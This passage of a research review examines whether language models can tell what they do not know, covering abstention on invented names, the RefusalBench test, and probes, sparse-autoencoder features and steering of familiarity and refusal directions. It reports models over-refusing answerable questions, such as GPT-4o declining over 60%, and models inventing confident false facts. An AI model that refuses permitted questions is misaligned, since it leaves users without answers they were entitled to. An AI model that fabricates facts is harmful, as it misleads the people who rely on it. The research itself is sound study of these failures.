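| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning effort) | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

GPT-OSS accepted 4% of the terms as real when asked directly, but explained 55% of them. It must therefore have explained many terms that it would have said were not real. So a model that fails to abstain may still have the information it needs to do so, as Gemini 3 Flash's effort ratings also suggested.

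The question about meaning is closer to a no-sample trial, because asking whether something exists warns the model that it might not, and monkeys get no such warning. But asking what a term means also implies that it means something, and a model trained to be helpful may accept this without checking.

Larger models were sometimes less reliable. In the Qwen 3 family, the error rate on questions about where an invented event or work was located fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% in the 14-billion-weight model, then rose to 43% in the 32-billion-weight model. Llama 3 70B also did worse than the 8B model on most types of question. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of the smaller models' success may come from abstaining more often in general.

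Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then claimed that a train derailment had grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta.

Many current chatbots search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps the chatbots abstain, because the search finds nothing and the chatbot reports that. This is useful to the person asking, but it isn't evidence that the model can tell what is in its own memory, since anyone could run the same search.

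Some models have little tendency to abstain. The Pythia models that Srinivas and colleagues used had only been trained to continue text. Given the start of a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they nearly always continued with something specific, even when the person was invented. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities the models gave to a specific wrong answer and to a vague but true one, such as "his hometown". For invented people, larger models gave the specific answer the higher probability, while smaller models gave it to the vague one. Sentences about where someone was born usually name a place, and the larger models may have learned this pattern better. Their failure to give vague answers is therefore weak evidence that they could not tell invented people from real ones.

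### Deleting the fact from a passage

An experimenter can come closer to the monkey's task by keeping the question the same and removing the information needed to answer it, which is easy when that information is in a passage in the prompt. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 questions that all of the leading models tested could answer using a passage. Language models then damaged the passage or the question in one of six ways, such as leaving out a necessary fact, adding a contradiction or making the wording ambiguous. If the damage was slight enough, the model being tested was still supposed to answer. Otherwise it had to refuse and choose a code for the reason.

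The models could answer every original question, so question difficulty can't explain why they fail on the damaged version. The test also doesn't need names that look invented. The experimenter can ask about the same company's chief executive with and without the sentence that names her, whereas the real and fictitious halves of Itai and colleagues' pairs use different names.

No model did well on all six kinds of damage together. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have refused. In a harder version with several passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 47.4%, and Claude's fell to 36.1%. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (correlation of −0.78).

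The models handled missing information better than most other kinds of damage. But they tended to give "missing information" as the reason when something else was wrong, and this code made up a quarter of their predictions in the single-passage version. A model that used it every time would get a perfect score on the passages with a missing fact. As with fictitious entities, a model's score on those passages means little without its score on the others.

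Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, included questions that require facts from several documents, and made some unanswerable by removing one document. They compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. The higher-scoring token predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. On the questions with missing documents, Qwen 3.5 9B was the best of ten small models at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given a random pair with one of each, it leaned more towards answering the answerable question about 91% of the time. But across these and two other sets of questions, the ten models leaned towards answering an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones. Gemma 3 4B had the highest rate, at 41%.

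Deleting a fact from a passage makes the comparison fairer but changes what is being compared. The passage is still in the prompt when the model chooses, like a sample left on the screen, so the model can tell that the fact is missing by reading the passage, as any careful reader could.

The missing fact may also still be in the model's weights, since the single-passage questions come from Wikipedia and leading models probably learned many of the answers in training. A model that refuses because the passage lacks the answer may be setting aside something it remembers. This is right when a user wants answers from a particular document, but it is nearly the opposite of declining because it has no memory of the answer.

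### Teaching some facts and withholding others

By controlling what the model learns, an experimenter could remove the fact from memory without changing the question. Suppose she invents 200 towns and gives each a founding year. She trains a model on articles about 100 of them, picked at random, and then asks it when each of the 200 was founded. She trains a second copy of the original model on articles about the other 100 and asks it the same questions.

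Each question would then be an ordinary trial for one copy and a no-sample trial for the other. If both copies abstained mainly on the towns they had not learned about, the look of the names could not explain it, because every name would be taught to one copy and not the other. The questions about taught towns would have correct answers, so the experimenter could also measure the difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests.

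This design would also help address Moran and Whiting's objection that a model's confidence predicts other models' performance about as well as its own. Ordinary fictitious entities can't address it, because no model knows anything about them, so every model should abstain on the same questions. With the towns, each copy's abstentions should predict its own errors but not the other copy's.

The model could still abstain whenever a town's name was unfamiliar, without checking whether it knew the founding year, because it would have seen only the taught towns' names in training. To prevent this, the experimenter could also train the model on articles about the withheld towns that leave out the founding year. If it still abstained on those towns, it would have to be using something more specific than familiarity with the name.

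FictionalQA, a dataset for studying how models memorise and acquire knowledge, already provides some of the material for such an experiment. Itai and colleagues took their fictional names from it, but their models had not learned the fictional facts, so the researchers could compare only fictional names with real ones.

Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that teaching a model new facts in this way can itself make it hallucinate more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained to believe false facts. The researchers asked each model whether 24 invented things and 24 real things of the same types were real, and measured the probability it gave to "real" rather than "fictional". The average difference between real and invented things was 0.938 before training and 0.620 after one method of training. The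 trained model was about as sure as before that the real things were real, but it gave the invented ones about a one-in-three chance of being real. A second method reduced the difference less, to 0.842.

The study did not compare facts a model had learned with similar facts researchers had withheld, so it can't show whether a model would abstain on the right towns. It does suggest that just learning about the other towns may make a model more willing to believe in the withheld ones. The model would then abstain less on both groups, but the experimenter could still compare them unless the model stopped abstaining altogether.

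## What inside a model separates known names from unknown ones

A model's replies may not show whether it declined a question because it lacks the fact or only because the name is unfamiliar. With an open model, researchers can record the network's internal activity as it reads the name, then change that activity and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the list has 2,560 numbers, so it defines a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. If known names tend to lie in one part of this space and unknown names in another, the direction from one group to the other represents the difference between them.

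A linear probe is a simple formula for telling the two groups apart. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

Researchers choose the weights so that known names score high and unknown names score low, then test the formula on names they left out. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen known name scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A probe with a high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about whether a name is known, but the model may not use it.

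Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels, so they don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, as they do with a probe. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of features. Training penalizes it for every feature it uses, so only a few are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it. Each feature has its own direction, and adding up the directions of the active features approximately reproduces the original activations.

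Researchers can then add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running (steering), or remove the direction. If steering changes the answer, the direction can affect the answer. But the amount added may be far larger than anything that occurs in normal use, so a change in the answer after removing the direction is usually better evidence that the model relies on it.

### A feature for unknown names

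Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for a recognition signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, classed it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and left out the rest. The labels therefore reflect what each model could recall, not whether the entity exists.

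For each feature, the researchers took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. Some features separated the two groups well for all four types of entity. One was active on the known names "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. Features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended.

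Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller Gemma model as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused some of them. Adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and adding the known-name feature made it refuse slightly fewer. The added vector was about twice as large as the model's activations, so this alone would be weak evidence about normal behaviour. But refusals also fell sharply when they removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, which suggests the model normally relies on it. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

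These features already appear in the base model, before the post-training that teaches a model to refuse. Pretraining seems to produce a recognition signal that post-training then connects to refusal.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some components of the model, called attention heads, carry facts from the name to the place where the model produces its answer. Adding the feature to a known name made these heads attend less to the name. The feature may therefore cause refusals partly by making facts harder to retrieve.

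### Refusing by default

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism that connects recognition to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Itai and colleagues summarise it, the model refuses by default, and features that indicate a known entity suppress the refusal. The table shows how this mechanism handles two names when the user asks which sport each person plays.

| | Michael Batkin (unknown) | Michael Jordan (known) |
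|---|---|---|
| Chat format | Activates "can't answer" features | Activates "can't answer" features |
| Name | Activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features | Activates features specific to Jordan, and through them "known answer" features |
| Effect on refusal | Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features | The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features |
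| Reply | An apology for finding no record of him | "Basketball" |

When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave an evasive reply such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect. The table probably shows only part of what happens.

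The mechanism resembles J. David Smith and colleagues' model of animal behaviour, in which a constant tendency to decline competes with the possible answers. In Haiku, recognising the *name* in the question also suppresses refusal.

### How familiar is a name?

Srinivas and colleagues trained linear probes to tell real names from invented ones in the Pythia models. In models with more than 2 billion weights, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.9, with the best results just before the middle layers. The probes did worst on the set of people whose places of birth and death the models had to supply. That set also had the most invented names that appeared in the training text, so weaker results would be expected if the probes detect whether a name appeared there. The same models nearly always gave an invented person a specific birthplace, so the information was present in the models but had little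 effect on what they wrote.

A probe might also separate real names from invented ones by their spelling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models on the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented ones. In the largest model of each of four families, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A program given only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling could explain much of the probes' success, but not all of it.

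Comparing real names with each other is more informative. Brzezinka checked whether the probe's score rose with the number of views each name's Polish Wikipedia page had received. The rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the Bielik and PLLuM models, which were trained on large amounts of Polish text, and at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models.

Two of the PLLuM models began as general-purpose models, so Brzezinka could test them before and after their Polish training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The names were the same both times, so their spelling and fame can't explain the rise. The signal depends on what the particular model has read, which is some evidence that models don't rely only on a shared sense of difficulty. However, better general knowledge of Polish could also have strengthened the signal.

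### From familiarity to refusal

In three of the four families, the signal never led to a refusal. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers and no refusals. Gemma-4-12B refused often, but its refusals also depended on the subject. It refused between 52% and 64% of the time on real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time on real cities. It seems to refuse more readily when asked about people, in addition to any effect of whether it knows the name.

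For a steering experiment, Brzezinka used an older set of athlete names: 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 invented. Before he intervened, Gemma refused 24% of the questions about famous athletes, 81% of those about obscure ones and 64% of those about invented ones. The higher rate for obscure athletes than for invented ones could be due to chance because there were so few names, but the results give no evidence that Gemma refused because names looked invented.

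He then computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the average activations for the other two groups from the average for famous athletes. Pushing the model away from familiarity made it refuse every question about a famous athlete. When he pushed it towards familiarity, it stopped refusing questions about obscure and invented athletes altogether and made up fluent biographies for them. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced garbled text but no refusals.

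This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so. Brzezinka acknowledges this, because he steered the model throughout its answer and tested the steering on the same athletes he had used to calculate the direction. Without steering, low familiarity scores predicted which famous athletes Gemma refused to describe (AUROC 0.96), but familiarity hardly predicted refusals among obscure and invented athletes (about 0.6).

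### Other reasons to refuse

Models also refuse harmful requests and ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. Itai and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind of abstention in Qwen3-4B, using 64 pairs of questions for each. Steering with one direction often affected other kinds of abstention. For example, the model had correctly questioned whether the film *When We First Met* has a character called Susie Trenton. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model answered that an actress called Emily Lacey played her, inventing both the actress and the role.

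The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a cosine of 0.19. Cosine measures how closely two directions align, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably real, but small.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much closer alignment in six other models, with cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where it was strongest. They matched the two kinds of question by topic, for instance by asking for the phone number of an invented person and of a real one. They also kept only questions that all six models refused and similar ones that all six answered. Their directions may therefore largely represent the decision to refuse, whatever the reason. The reasons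 became easier to tell apart in later layers.

So a direction can make a model claim ignorance, or stop it from doing so, without carrying any information about what the model remembers. Brzezinka's familiarity direction is at least distinct from the refusal direction he calculated separately in Gemma, since the cosine between the two was only −0.14.

### A familiar name and an unknown fact

A model can recognise a name but lack the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not do so with confidence. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous in the field, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the same "known answer" features as Michael Jordan's. When the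 researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied errors of this kind in two small open models. One example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", but it can also lead to the false statement that he was born in Chicago.

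They asked Llama 3 8B for 12,293 facts, and it got 8,787 wrong. To sort the errors, they stopped information from passing from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the error was *associated*, meaning it drew on what the model had learned about the name. The rest were *unassociated*. The 1,406 associated errors were more common for popular subjects.

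| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

About one error in 95 was associated for the least popular subjects, compared with nearly three in ten for the most popular. Familiarity therefore makes both correct answers and associated errors more likely.

Associated errors are hard to detect from inside the model. The best probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the figure for associated errors was only 0.69. The probability the model assigned to its answer was no better than chance at identifying associated errors (0.49), since it was about as high for them as for correct answers.

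Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among those it had answered correctly. Training it directly on questions that had led to associated errors raised its refusals of new ones only to 33%.

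Part of this follows from how they sorted the errors. Correct answers depend heavily on the name, so errors selected because they also depend heavily on it are likely to resemble correct answers inside the model. But these errors exist however they are sorted, and a signal based on the name would miss them.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* found the same separation between recognising a name and getting the facts right. In all four Bielik models, activity inside the network distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models, from smallest to largest, described only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. More lenient marking raised these numbers to 6, 16, 24 and 33. When the small models failed, they mostly identified the athlete correctly but added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer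 Robert Lewandowski never won. The four models refused twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

Newer models also make the opposite mistake of treating made-up names as known. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, which counts a name as recognised only if the model states a true, specific fact that it could not have guessed from the question. Passing this test shows only that the model has some information about the person, which may not include what a user asks for.

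Some signals are more specific than familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues looked at activations after the whole question, just before the answer, and found a feature that predicted which answers would be wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. This is well below the scores for recognising names, but the feature concerns the question and not just the name. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree predicted errors fairly well in Brzezinka's four largest models (0.76 to 0.81). Cheang and colleagues found that such checks also detect associated errors poorly, probably because a strong association produces the same wrong answer each time.

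### Familiarity in monkeys and in models

A monkey in a memory test can use familiarity to pick the correct answer, but when someone asks a language model about a familiar name, recognising the name doesn't supply the answer. The model is more like a party guest who recognises an acquaintance but can't recall his name. If the guest took recognising the face as a sign that he knew the name, he would confidently say the wrong name.

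Nothing in these experiments suggests that familiarity works by the same mechanism in monkeys and in models.

The closer comparison is with the monkeys that had to remember which of two familiar photographs came first. The equivalent for a model would be two questions about the same famous person, one it can answer and one it can't. The name is equally familiar in both, so a model that declined only the second would need information about the fact itself, unless it was going by the type of question. Birthplaces may be easier than paper titles, for example, so researchers would have to include people for whom the model can answer only the harder type.

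Whether familiarity counts as memory monitoring depends on what information it carries and whether the model uses it. In the Bielik models, the signal carried information about what they had learned but almost never led to a refusal, so the models were not monitoring their memory in any useful sense. The direction for harmful requests could change whether Qwen3-4B admitted ignorance, but researchers derived it from questions unrelated to memory, so it is only a cause of refusal.

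The unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 is a better candidate for memory monitoring. It was active on names about which the model could recall nothing correct, and removing it made the model refuse less. This is a simple form of monitoring, because information about the model's memory affects whether it answers. But the feature tracks only whether the model knows the name, so a model that relied on it alone would still answer the question about Karpathy.
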